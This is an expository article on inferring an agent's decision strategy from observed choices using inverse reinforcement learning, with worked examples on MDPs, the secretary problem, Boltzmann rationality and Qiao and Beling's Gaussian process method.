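# Recognising an agent's decision strategy from its choices: inferred rewards, bounded rationality and the limits of the inference

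## What is a decision strategy, and how does recognising one differ from recognising a goal?

Strategy recognition means inferring, from a record of an agent's choices, the rule the agent used to make them. The agent can be a person, an animal or a trading program. The observer sees the situations the agent faced and what it did in each, but not its internal workings. Psychologists try to recognise strategies when they study how people search for a flat or a job, as do market analysts when they want to know what kind of algorithm has just started trading.

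Qifeng Qiao and Peter Beling, systems engineers at the University of Virginia, developed one approach between 2011 and 2013. For each agent, they infer a reward function, which assigns each situation a number for how much it is worth to the agent. They choose the numbers so that an agent seeking high ones would make roughly the observed choices, and then sort the agents by these numbers. This seems an odd way to look for strategies, because a reward function appears to describe what an agent wants, while a strategy is how the agent tries to get it. Understanding the approach requires some of the mathematics of sequential choice.

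### Choosing in sequence

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. For example, a commuter drives from home to the office each morning, either over a bridge or round the ring road. The bridge has a barrier that lifts with probability one half in any given minute. The ring road has no barrier, but it has two stretches that take a minute each. The *states* of the MDP are the places she can be: home, bridge, first stretch, second stretch and office. The *actions* are the moves open to her; at home she can take either route, and everywhere else she can only drive on. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after an action (from the bridge, one half for the office and one half for another minute at the bridge). The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, here 1 for the office and 0 for everything else, and the trip ends when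 she arrives. The *discount factor*, written γ and set here at 0.9, shrinks later rewards, so a reward of 1 three moves ahead is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 now. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on how she got there.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action by looking at the current state alone. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards for someone who starts in s and follows the policy. The *Q-value* of an action is the same sum for someone who takes that action first and follows the policy from then on. When the reward depends only on the state,

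Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest Q-value.

The commuter's ring road route takes exactly three moves, so its Q-value at home is 0.729. At the bridge, the value V satisfies V = 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × V), which gives V = 0.818. Discounting once more for the drive from home gives a Q-value of 0.736. Both routes take three minutes on average, but the bridge has a slightly higher Q-value because discounting raises the value of an early arrival more than it lowers the value of a late one.

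An observer who follows her for one morning records a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and the actions she took in them: at home, take the bridge; at the bridge, drive on; still at the bridge, drive on; arrive at the office.

### Goal, reward, policy, strategy

Suppose the observer has a month of such trajectories. He could try to infer several different things from them, which writers on this subject don't always distinguish.

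Her *goal* is the state she is trying to bring about, here being at the office. Her reward function also covers what happens on the way. If waiting at the barrier irritates her, so that each minute there has a reward of −0.05 instead of 0, the Q-value of the bridge drops to 0.655 and she takes the ring road, though her goal hasn't changed. Her policy is then "at home, take the ring road". Her *decision strategy* is the most general of these, because it may use everything she has seen so far. She might take the bridge on ordinary days but avoid it for a week whenever the barrier has held her up for ten minutes. No policy of the five-state MDP can express that habit, because the state "home" doesn't include past delays.

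Agents with the same goal can follow different strategies. *Recognition of Agents Based on Observation of Their Sequential Behavior* (Qiao and Beling, 2013) illustrates this with two groups of simulated travellers on a grid. All of them may want to reach the destination in the shortest time, but one group keeps near the border, where the scenery is better, and the other cuts through the middle to avoid traffic. Agents can also share a strategy while pursuing different goals. For example, if two drivers always stick to the ring road, one may be heading for an office and the other for the school next door.

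Why would an observer want the reward function when a policy already predicts the next move? The best answer concerns change. Suppose the city removes the barrier. An observer who has learned only "she takes the ring road" will go on predicting the ring road. An observer who has learned her rewards can redo the sum: the bridge now has a Q-value of 0.765 against 0.729, so she should switch. Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, make the general form of this argument. A policy depends on both the rewards and the dynamics of the environment, they point out, so it may stop being optimal when the dynamics change, whereas the reward function can serve to compute a new one. (This assumes that the observer got the reward function right, and that the agent re-plans when the world changes. Someone who drives by habit won't.)

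Rucker and colleagues also use the vocabulary in a way that can mislead a newcomer. They distinguish four levels of planning: goals, objectives that measure whether one has reached a goal, strategies for meeting the objectives, and tactics, which are the low-level actions. In the combat game they study, both sides have the goal of winning, and one side may pursue it by assaulting, flanking or falling back. This fits the distinctions above. But when they translate the levels into an MDP, the goal becomes "maximise expected future reward", the tactics become the observed state-action pairs, and the objectives and the strategy both go into the reward function. Two agents with different strategies then have different rewards more or less by definition. This assumption is convenient for recognising strategies by inferring rewards, but it fails when two people want exactly the same thing and go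 about getting it differently.

### Recognising goals from a list

Most earlier work on explaining an agent's actions tried to identify the agent's goals. Computer scientists call this task plan recognition or goal recognition. For decades, they mostly had an expert write a library of the plans people use for each goal, then used a program to match the observed actions against those plans.

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) does without the library of plans. It describes the task as planning in reverse, because the recogniser starts from actions and looks for goals. The method still needs a description of what each action does and a set of possible goals. A goal accounts for the observations if at least one lowest-cost plan for reaching it contains the observed actions in the observed order. To test this, the method compares the lowest cost of reaching the goal with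 the lowest cost of reaching it while also performing the observed actions in that order. It keeps the goal if the two costs are equal.

In one example of goal recognition, an agent starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and, later, from F to G. No shortest route to C includes both moves, so the method rules out C. Shortest routes to I and to K include both, so the method returns both rooms without ranking them by likelihood. In another example, an agent rearranges lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". Each word takes at least 14 moves. After three observed moves, only "tray" can still be spelled in 14 moves in total, so the observer concludes that the agent is spelling "tray".

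Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, approached the same task from psychology. They modelled how people interpret one another's actions, and tested their models against the judgements of people who watched animated figures move through simple mazes. Each maze is an MDP in which every move carries a small penalty until the figure reaches its goal. They assume that the figure plans well but imperfectly, usually but not always taking the best step. Bayes' rule then turns the observed steps into probabilities for the possible goals. These probabilities also provide the ranking that Ramírez and Geffner's basic method lacks.

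Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the inference needs strong prior assumptions about what goals an agent could have. They open with the example of a woman who walks down a street, pauses, turns and runs back the other way. She may have been moving erratically towards her destination, or she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and set off on her next errand. To cover such cases, they expand the definition of a goal to include goals that change over time and goals with subgoals.

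Even with this wider list of goals, the observer assumes how the agent chooses and infers only what it wants, which is the main difference from strategy recognition. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the agent follows an optimal plan, and Baker and colleagues assume that it follows a nearly optimal one. This approach is sensible when the agents are competent and the observer can list what they might want, but it is of little use for telling apart two agents who want the same thing.

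### Recognising agents without a list

Qiao and Beling study cases that the list doesn't cover. The idea first appears in Qiao's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Approaches to Epistemic Learning with Application to Decision Strategy Recognition*, which he completed at the University of Virginia in April 2012. The dissertation is mainly about algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour when the rest of the MDP is known. Most researchers used IRL to make a machine imitate an expert, but Qiao suggested that an observer could use the inferred rewards as a "signature" to recognise who an agent is and what strategy it follows.

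The two 2013 papers turn this suggestion into a defined problem. The observer has a set of trajectories for each of several agents. In the *classification* version, some agents have labels for their decision-making patterns, and the observer must find a function that assigns the right label to a new agent. In the *clustering* version, no agents have labels, and the observer must divide them into non-overlapping groups with similar patterns. Both versions assign agents to groups without requiring the observer to identify any agent's goal or plan.

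Their applications explain why their aim was so modest. A driving instructor may want to separate defensive from aggressive drivers, but a list of goals wouldn't help because all of them are trying to avoid kerbs and collisions. A web shop may want to group visitors by what they click, because marketing that works on one member of a group may work on the others. It doesn't need an exact account of anyone's intentions. In high-frequency trading, regulators and competitors would like to identify new players from their orders, but Qiao and Beling see "little hope in learning the precise strategies" these players use.

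There are more direct ways to attempt this. *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (Qiao and Beling, 2013), a preprint of the same work, describes security staff who use a checklist of suspicious behaviour, such as loitering or wearing a warm coat on a hot day, and treat a person as a threat when enough items apply. Writing such a checklist takes a lot of experience, and every new setting needs its own. Qiao and Beling prefer an approach from image recognition, where a computer represents each picture as a long vector of numbers for colour, texture and so on, and then sorts the vectors. An agent can also be represented as a vector, but it is an open question which numbers to use. They could be counts of the states and actions in the raw trajectories. Qiao and Beling propose using the recovered reward, which in the simplest case is one number for each state, so that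 each agent becomes a point in a space of rewards.

They aren't entirely consistent about what those numbers mean. In the preprint, they assume that the reward function encodes the agent's goal. In the conference paper, they call it a high-level abstraction of the agent's behaviour, a weaker claim but enough for sorting agents. In both papers, they add that the method may work even when the agent isn't rational and the observer has little chance of learning its precise goals.

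### The secretary problem

Testing that last claim requires agents that share a goal, use different strategies and mostly fall short of the optimum. Qiao and Beling used agents solving a classic puzzle from probability theory, which is the running example from here on.

An employer interviews N applicants for one post, one at a time and in random order. After each interview she can rank that applicant against everyone she has seen so far, but she knows nothing about those still to come. She must hire or reject on the spot, and she can't call anyone back. If she reaches the last applicant, she must hire that person. She succeeds only if she hires the best of all N.

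An applicant who is the best so far is a *candidate*. The very first applicant is always a candidate, and it never makes sense to hire a non-candidate before the end, since somebody better has already left the building. Everything therefore depends on which candidate to take. Qiao and Beling use three rules, each with one adjustable number:

- **The cutoff rule**, with cutoff h: reject the first h − 1 applicants, then hire the next candidate.
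- **The successive non-candidate counting rule**, with number k: hire the first candidate who comes after k non-candidates in a row since the last candidate.
- **The candidate counting rule**, with number ℓ: let ℓ candidates go by, then hire the next one.

Four applicants are enough to see how a rule performs. Take the cutoff rule with h = 2, so that the employer rejects the first applicant and hires the next candidate. The best applicant is equally likely to be in any of the four places. If the best comes first, she has already rejected that person and fails. If the best comes second, she always succeeds. If the best comes third, she succeeds provided that she didn't hire the second applicant, which requires the first applicant to be better than the second and has probability 1/2. If the best comes fourth, the first applicant must be the best of the first three, which has probability 1/3.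 Her chance of success is therefore

¼ × (0 + 1 + ½ + ⅓) = 11/24,

or about 46%. Hiring the first applicant outright gives 6/24, and rejecting two before choosing gives 10/24, so h = 2 is the best cutoff for four applicants.

No other rule based on ranks does better, because the optimal strategy for any N is a cutoff rule. Samuels shows that for large N, an employer who lets a fraction x of the applicants go by succeeds with probability close to −x ln x. This is highest at x = 1/e, about 37%, where the chance of success is also 1/e. The peak is rather flat, so an employer who lets half the applicants go by still succeeds about 35% of the time. An observer would have a hard time telling these two employers apart from their success rates alone, and would have to look at their choices.

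Rapoport, Seale and Spiliopoulos (2022), in *Progressive stopping heuristics that excel in individual and competitive sequential search*, note that experimenters have found subjects using all three rules. They also explain that most people shouldn't be expected to find the optimum, because doing so takes dynamic programming, whose formal language is foreign to most decision-makers. An employer can follow a rule based on counting candidates without doing any dynamic programming.

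Economists and psychologists call this *bounded rationality*, choice under limits of computation, information or memory. Economic theory had assumed an agent who knows all the options, foresees all the consequences and can solve any resulting optimisation problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 to replace this agent with one whose behaviour is "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms have. The term now covers many theories, some about how people decide and others about how they should. Under any of them, an employer with a badly chosen cutoff and an employer who counts non-candidates can both be trying to hire the best applicant, and both fall short of the optimum in ways an observer could learn to recognise.

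The secretary problem also shows that the same strategy can serve different goals. Rapoport and colleagues discuss a variant in which the employer wants the hired applicant's expected rank to be as good as possible, so hiring the second-best applicant is nearly as good as hiring the best. The optimal rule for that goal has several thresholds, but the employer could still use a plain cutoff rule. An observer could then see her make the same choices as an employer who cares only about hiring the very best applicant.

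The two counting rules pose a further difficulty for the observer. Qiao and Beling model the secretary problem as a small MDP whose state records only the position of the current applicant, given that this applicant is a candidate. For example, if the third of four applicants is a candidate and the employer has hired nobody yet, the state is "3", whatever happened earlier. A cutoff rule, which accepts a candidate at position h or later, is a policy of this MDP, but the counting rules generally are not, because they also depend on the earlier applicants.

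| Rule | If the second applicant was a candidate | If the second applicant was not | Chance of hiring the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, h = 3 | hire the third | hire the third | 10/24 |
| Successive non-candidates, k = 1 | reject the third | hire the third | 8/24 |
| Candidates, ℓ = 2 | hire the third | reject the third | 8/24 |

With these settings the two counting rules succeed equally often and prescribe opposite choices in the same state. An MDP whose states included the whole record of earlier candidates could express all three rules as policies, but Qiao and Beling note that its state space would be exponentially larger. They keep the smaller MDP and infer each employer's rewards as if the employer were following one of its policies.

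## How does inverse Bayesian learning get from actions to rewards?

The observer starts with an MDP that lacks only its reward function and a record of what one agent did in it. A world with two states, A and B, can illustrate the whole inference. At every step the agent can go to A or go to B (going to its current state means staying put), and the move always succeeds. The observer sees it go to B every time, from both states. The reward depends only on the state, so the two unknowns are r_A and r_B.

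### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Suppose for now that the agent chooses optimally. Then going to B must be at least as good as going to A, so V(B) ≥ V(A) under the policy "always go to B". An agent that starts in B collects r_B at every step, while one that starts in A collects r_A once and r_B at every later step. The two streams differ only in their first term, so V(B) − V(A) = r_B − r_A, and the observer learns that r_B ≥ r_A.

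The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the same condition for any finite MDP. Write r for the vector of rewards, P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and P_a for the matrix that applies if the agent takes action a in every state. The values under the policy satisfy V = r + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when

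(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

This gives one inequality for each state and action, comparing what follows the observed action with what follows the alternative. In the two-state world, they all reduce to r_B − r_A ≥ 0.

The reward r = 0 satisfies all of these inequalities, whatever the agent did. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate because it makes every policy optimal. The same is true of any reward that is equal in all states.

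The observer could exclude these solutions by requiring strict inequalities, but then some behaviour would have no explanation. Suppose an agent alternates between A and B. Moving from A to B is strictly better than staying only if B is worth more than A, and moving back requires the opposite. Only equal rewards make both moves optimal, and they leave the agent indifferent between moving and staying. In Komanduru and Honorio's geometric description of the general case, some reward makes a policy strictly optimal if and only if the inequalities' coefficient vectors all lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin. The alternating agent's two vectors point in opposite directions, so no such plane exists.

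Even when a strict solution exists, there are infinitely many, so the observer needs another criterion to choose among them. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They add up, over all states, the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one, then subtract a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. They also cap the size of each reward. The result is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

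In the two-state world, the program maximises 2(r_B − r_A) − λ(|r_A| + |r_B|). If the cap is 1, it gives r_A = −1 and r_B = +1 when λ is below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2. The cap and the penalty set these values, since the agent's behaviour determines only which of the two rewards is larger. Ng and Russell call their criteria "natural heuristics", which seems fair, but they don't derive them from any claim about the agent.

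(All of this takes the transition probabilities as known. If the observer must estimate them from trajectories, Komanduru and Honorio prove that for n states and k actions, a number of samples of order n² log(nk) is enough for their own version of the program to return a reward that really makes the policy optimal. The guarantee requires that a strict solution exists.)

### Bayes' rule over rewards

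In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir put a probability distribution over all possible rewards instead of searching for a single best one. They argue that a typical problem doesn't contain enough information to identify one reward. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which it may randomly stay or move to either of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain why it returns.

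Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward vector r after the observer has seen the state-action pairs O:

p(r | O) = p(O | r) × p(r) / p(O).

The *prior* p(r) expresses what the observer believed about the rewards beforehand. The *likelihood* p(O | r) is the probability that an agent with rewards r would have acted as this one did. The result, p(r | O), is the *posterior*. The likelihood is a product with one factor for each observed choice:

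p(O | r) = p(a₁ | s₁, r) × p(a₂ | s₂, r) × … × p(a_T | s_T, r).

For this product, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward rather than exploring, and that it follows a fixed policy. An employer who uses one of the counting rules in the secretary problem violates the second assumption.

The product leaves out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. These depend on the environment, not on the agent's rewards, so they would multiply the likelihood of every reward vector by the same amount. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) conclude that asking an expert what she would do in each of ten states gives the same evidence about her rewards as watching her pass through those states and make the same choices.

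Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors over rewards. A uniform distribution suits an observer who knows only the range of the rewards. A Gaussian or a Laplacian distribution (which has a sharper peak at zero) suits problems in which most states have rewards close to zero. If the agent is probably heading for a few goal states, they suggest a distribution with peaks at both the low and high ends of the range.

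An observer who wants to report a single reward vector can use the *maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate*, the vector with the highest posterior probability, which maximises log p(O | r) + log p(r). Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's method returns the MAP estimate for a Laplacian prior when the agent is optimal and the observer knows its whole policy. Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards was therefore in effect a prior. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) shows that several later methods also compute MAP estimates, with different priors and different measures of fit.

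The remaining term, p(a | s, r), is the probability that an agent with rewards r takes action a in state s. It contains all of the observer's assumptions about the agent's rationality. Qiao and Beling use three versions of it.

### An agent that never errs

The simplest version assigns probability 1 to an action with the highest Q-value and 0 to any other. Rewards that satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities then keep their prior probability (up to a common factor), and all others drop out. With a Gaussian prior that has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, Qiao and Beling show that the MAP estimate solves

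minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ), subject to the inequalities and to upper and lower bounds on r.

This is a convex quadratic program that finds the permitted point nearest to the prior mean, with distances scaled by Σ. Its objective is bowl-shaped and the permitted region has flat sides, so a standard solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

In the two-state world, let the prior be N(0, I), so that r_A and r_B are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The permitted region is the half-plane where r_B ≥ r_A. The MAP estimate is the point in this region nearest the prior mean, (0, 0). Since (0, 0) lies on the region's edge, the estimate is (0, 0) itself. If the inequality were strict, there would be no nearest point, but permitted points would still come arbitrarily close to (0, 0).

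The same collapse occurs in every MDP when the prior mean is zero, because r = 0 always satisfies the weak inequalities. The program then returns zero for every agent. Other prior means do only slightly better. With a prior mean of (0, 1), the program returns (0, 1) unchanged. With (1, 0), it returns (½, ½), where the agent is again indifferent. In general, the answer is either the prior mean or a point on the boundary of the region. Qiao and Beling print the inequalities with a strict sign but remark that r = 0 satisfies them, which is true only of the weak form. They don't report the prior mean they used in their experiments.

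The full posterior is more informative than its peak. Under the same prior, the difference r_B − r_A is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Once the observer knows that the difference is positive, its mean rises to 2/√π, or about 1.13, while the mean of the sum r_A + r_B stays at 0. The posterior mean of (r_A, r_B) is therefore about (−0.56, +0.56). Unlike the peak, this mean shows that the agent prefers B, although both come from the same prior, data and model of the agent.

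A summary also doesn't show how uncertain the observer still is. In this posterior, there is a one-in-four probability that both rewards are negative and B is only the less bad option.

The assumption of perfect rationality has two further drawbacks. First, evidence doesn't accumulate, since one move to B rules out half the plane of possible rewards and further moves to B change nothing. Second, the model can't handle mistakes. If the agent also goes to A even once, only rewards with r_A = r_B remain possible, and a Gaussian prior gives these probability zero, so the posterior is undefined.

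### An agent that errs

Ramachandran and Amir allow for mistakes by making better actions more probable, without making them certain. Their model is the *Boltzmann choice rule*:

p(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where Q* is the Q-value under a policy that is optimal for r, and the sum runs over all actions a′ open to the agent in s. The *rationality parameter* β controls how strongly Q-values govern choice. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best action.

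In the previous section, the commuter's Q-values were 0.736 for the bridge and 0.729 for the ring road. At β = 1 she takes the bridge 50.2% of the time, at β = 100 about 68%, and at β = 1,000 more than 99.9%. Under this rule, the more value a mistake loses, the rarer it is. This is a substantive assumption about how people err, and it doesn't suit an agent whose errors follow a different pattern. Modelling such an agent requires a richer account of its limits.

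Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, give the usual justification for the exponential form. Among all ways of choosing that achieve a given average Q-value, it has the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond that average. They interpret β as how rational the observer takes the agent to be. Ramachandran and Amir similarly describe it as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. In both readings the observer sets β, and its meaning depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the observer can determine the scale only from the prior.

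Ramachandran and Amir write the denominator as a normalising constant and drop it when they analyse their algorithm, whereas Choi and Kim write it out as a sum over actions. This sum depends on r, so leaving it out changes the answer. For example, adding 1 to every reward has no effect on anyone's choices, but it raises every Q-value, so without the sum the observer would count the higher rewards as a better fit.

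In the two-state world, the Q-values of the two actions differ by γ(r_B − r_A), and the agent goes to B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βγ(r_B − r_A))). At r = 0 this is one half, so ten moves to B in a row would be a coincidence of 1 in 1,024. Zero is no longer an adequate explanation, and the MAP estimate moves away from it. By symmetry it has the form (−x, +x), and after n moves to B, x solves

x = nβγ / (1 + exp(2βγx)).

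With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, this gives 0.32 after one move, 1.10 after ten and 2.08 after a hundred. Evidence now accumulates, but two identical agents get different recovered rewards if the observer watches one for longer. To compare agents, the observer should watch them for equally long or compare only the directions of their reward vectors.

The choice of β matters as much as the data. These are the recovered rewards for an agent that has moved to B ten times, with γ = 0.9 and, except for the linear program, the prior N(0, I):

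| Method | r_A | r_B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program, cap of 1, λ below 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Perfect rationality, MAP estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect rationality, posterior mean | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1, MAP estimate | −0.43 | +0.43 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, MAP estimate | −1.10 | +1.10 |
| Boltzmann, β = 10, MAP estimate | −0.31 | +0.31 |
| Boltzmann, β = 100, MAP estimate | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The recovered gap first grows with β and then shrinks. At low β, the observer treats the agent as nearly random and learns little from its moves, so the prior keeps the inferred rewards close to zero. If the observer instead assumes a high β, even a tiny gap is enough to explain ten consistent moves, and the prior pulls the rewards down to that level. As β goes to infinity, this shrinkage becomes the collapse seen under perfect rationality.

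Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated suboptimal agents in randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. One kind of agent learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean was substantially closer to the true rewards than the estimate from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies derived from it lost less value. Neither kind of agent chose by the Boltzmann rule, so this is some evidence that the rule can be useful even when it doesn't describe exactly how an agent chooses.

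In their 2013 conference paper, Qiao and Beling use the Boltzmann rule through an existing algorithm that they call maximum likelihood IRL. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of state features, starts from random weights, and repeatedly adjusts them to make the observed actions more probable. The user sets β and the number of steps in advance. The lack of a prior can strongly affect the result. If the two features simply mark the states A and B, the likelihood in the two-state world keeps rising as the gap between r_A and r_B grows, so the size of the recovered gap depends on when the algorithm stops. The likelihood doesn't depend on the sum r_A + r_B, so that sum keeps its random starting value, and two runs on the same agent can produce different rewards.

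### Preference graphs and smooth rewards

Qiao and Beling's own algorithm, Gaussian process IRL, drops the assumption that rewards depend only on the state and gives each action a its own reward r_a(s) in each state. A reward of 1 for leaving either state and 0 for staying can then explain the alternating agent. This adds many more unknowns, and the observer has usually seen the agent in only some of the states. The algorithm therefore needs a likelihood that works with partial records and a prior that spreads information from one state to another.

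The likelihood starts from a *preference graph* for each observed state. The actions the observer saw the agent take in that state form the top layer, and all others form the bottom layer. An arrow from a top action u to a bottom action v means that the agent strictly prefers u to v. A double arrow between two top actions means that the agent considers them equally good. If a driver at a junction has sometimes gone left, sometimes right and never straight on, the graph has a double arrow between left and right, and an arrow from each to straight on.

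Next, Qiao and Beling suppose that random Gaussian noise with variance σ² disturbs the value of each action. The difference between two noisy values has variance 2σ², so the probability of an arrow is

p(u → v | r) = Φ( (Q(s, u) − Q(s, v)) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Statisticians call this a probit model. It resembles the Boltzmann rule for two actions, with σ in the role of 1/β, and as σ shrinks to zero it turns back into the all-or-nothing likelihood. For a double arrow, they use a factor proportional to exp(−½(Q(s, u) − Q(s, v))²), which is largest when the two Q-values are equal. The likelihood of the whole record is the product over all arrows in all observed states.

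As Qiao and Beling define it, the graph records which actions the agent took in a state but not how often it took them. A driver who went left 99 times and right once gets the same double arrow as a driver who split evenly. The graph therefore omits information that the Boltzmann likelihood would use, which could make it harder to recognise strategies that differ mainly in how often they choose each action.

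The prior is a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. For each action, the rewards have mean zero, and the covariance between the rewards in states s and s′ is

k(s, s′) = exp(−½ κ ‖s − s′‖²) + σ_a² δ(s, s′),

where each state is a list of numerical features, κ sets how quickly the similarity fades, and δ is 1 if the states are the same and 0 otherwise. (Both papers print the exponent without its minus sign, but the 2013 paper adds that the covariance decreases with distance, which requires one.) States with similar features therefore tend to have similar rewards. In the secretary problem, such a prior pulls the reward for hiring a candidate at position 40 towards the reward for hiring one at position 41, which helps if the observer has seen a decision at only one of them.

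The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

1. **Find the rewards.** Hold κ, σ_a and σ fixed and compute the MAP estimate. This means minimising the sum of three terms: ½ r_aᵀ K_a⁻¹ r_a for each action, where K_a is the matrix of covariances; ½(Q(s, u) − Q(s, v))² for each double arrow; and −ln Φ(z) for each single arrow, where z is the argument of Φ in the formula above.
2. **Tune the prior and the noise.** Hold the rewards fixed and adjust κ, σ_a and σ by a gradient method, so as to make the observed graphs as probable as possible after averaging over rewards. The exact average is intractable, so Qiao and Beling use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior by a Gaussian centred on its peak. It rewards a good fit and penalises settings that are more flexible than the data warrant.

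The rewards from the first step change the best settings in the second, and the other way round, so the algorithm repeats both.

The first step is a convex problem, which Qiao and Beling solve by Newton's method. It is convex because they compute Q-values assuming the agent keeps following the observed policy, which makes each Q-value a linear function of the rewards. With the Boltzmann rule, the Q-values instead belong to the optimal policy for each candidate reward, and that policy changes as the reward changes. The posterior may then have several peaks, and a gradient method may reach one that isn't the highest. Qiao and Beling's method does, however, need a record of the agent's behaviour good enough to identify its policy.

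In 2012, Qiao and Beling compared this Gaussian process algorithm with their quadratic program and with Ng and Russell's linear method. In their experiments, an agent crosses a grid to a goal square, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.65, goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.15. When the observer had the complete policy, all three methods recovered rewards whose optimal policy was the observed one. On a 30 × 30 grid, a reinforcement learner took an average of 75 seconds to find that policy from the linear method's rewards, 64 from the quadratic program's and 35 from the Gaussian process's. Qiao and Beling suspect that their methods spread reward along the way to the goal, which gives the learner more guidance. If so, the learner is faster because the recovered rewards differ from the true ones in a helpful way, and its speed doesn't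 show that they are more accurate.

Another test limited the number of trajectories available to learn from, then measured how often an apprentice trained on the recovered rewards reached the teacher's goal in 1,000 new problems. The Gaussian process method did better than the linear one, especially with few trajectories, and its results varied less. In another experiment, a car too weak to climb straight out of a valley had to reverse up one slope to gather speed for the other. The observer saw what the teacher did in half of the states, for instance 60 out of 120, and the Gaussian process predicted the rewards in the rest. A driver trained on these rewards needed about as many steps to escape as one trained on the true rewards. This is good evidence that the smooth prior fills gaps sensibly when nearby states have similar rewards. However, all of these tests measure how well an apprentice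 imitates a competent teacher, and none involves telling two agents apart. An apprentice trained on a reward that is merely highest near the goal would probably do well on most of them.

### One reward vector or the whole posterior

Both of Qiao and Beling's methods report the MAP estimate, but researchers disagree about whether that is the right summary of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean because it minimises the expected squared error in the rewards, and they prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the rewards the agent might have. They think the posterior typically has several peaks, so the highest one, the MAP estimate, may not be representative.

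Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over infinitely many rewards that conflict with the data. They construct a chain of five states in which one action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and another jumps to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the agent should always try to go right, and the observer sees it do so in every state. The observer knows the three middle rewards and has to infer the two at the ends. Even when the prior is centred on the true values, the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the jump in the leftmost state, which contradicts the observed behaviour. The MAP estimate leads to the correct policy.

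The example depends on the noise model. If the observer assumes perfect rationality, the permitted rewards form a convex region, so their average is also permitted, as (−0.56, +0.56) was in the two-state world, although the MAP estimate can be zero. The Boltzmann rule leaves some probability on rewards outside the region. These can pull the mean outside it, so that the mean contradicts the data, but the MAP estimate is informative under this rule.

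Choi and Kim's larger experiments suggest that the prior matters more than the choice between the posterior mean and the MAP estimate. They used grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares, with ten trajectories of 50 steps each. On the smaller grid, with 36 unknown weights in the reward function and a uniform prior, the posterior mean was 3.27 away from the true weights and the MAP estimate 4.45. When both methods used the Gaussian prior from which Choi and Kim had drawn the weights, the distances fell to 0.86 and 0.83, but few observers know the true prior. Under the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four settings where they report both, yet it led to worse policies in three of them. An observer therefore has to decide whether he needs accurate rewards or accurate behaviour before he can choose the better summary.

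One can also sample from the whole posterior rather than choose a single reward vector. Ramachandran and Amir do this with PolicyWalk, a random walk through the space of rewards. From the current reward vector, the algorithm proposes a neighbouring one and checks whether the current policy is still optimal for it. If not, it updates the policy, which usually takes only a few steps because the rewards have barely changed. It then moves to the new vector with a probability that depends on the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, and otherwise stays. The term p(O) cancels in this ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region of the reward space in proportion to its posterior probability. With a uniform prior and a tight enough bound on the rewards, the number of steps needed for N states grows only as N² (times a factor for the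 desired accuracy).

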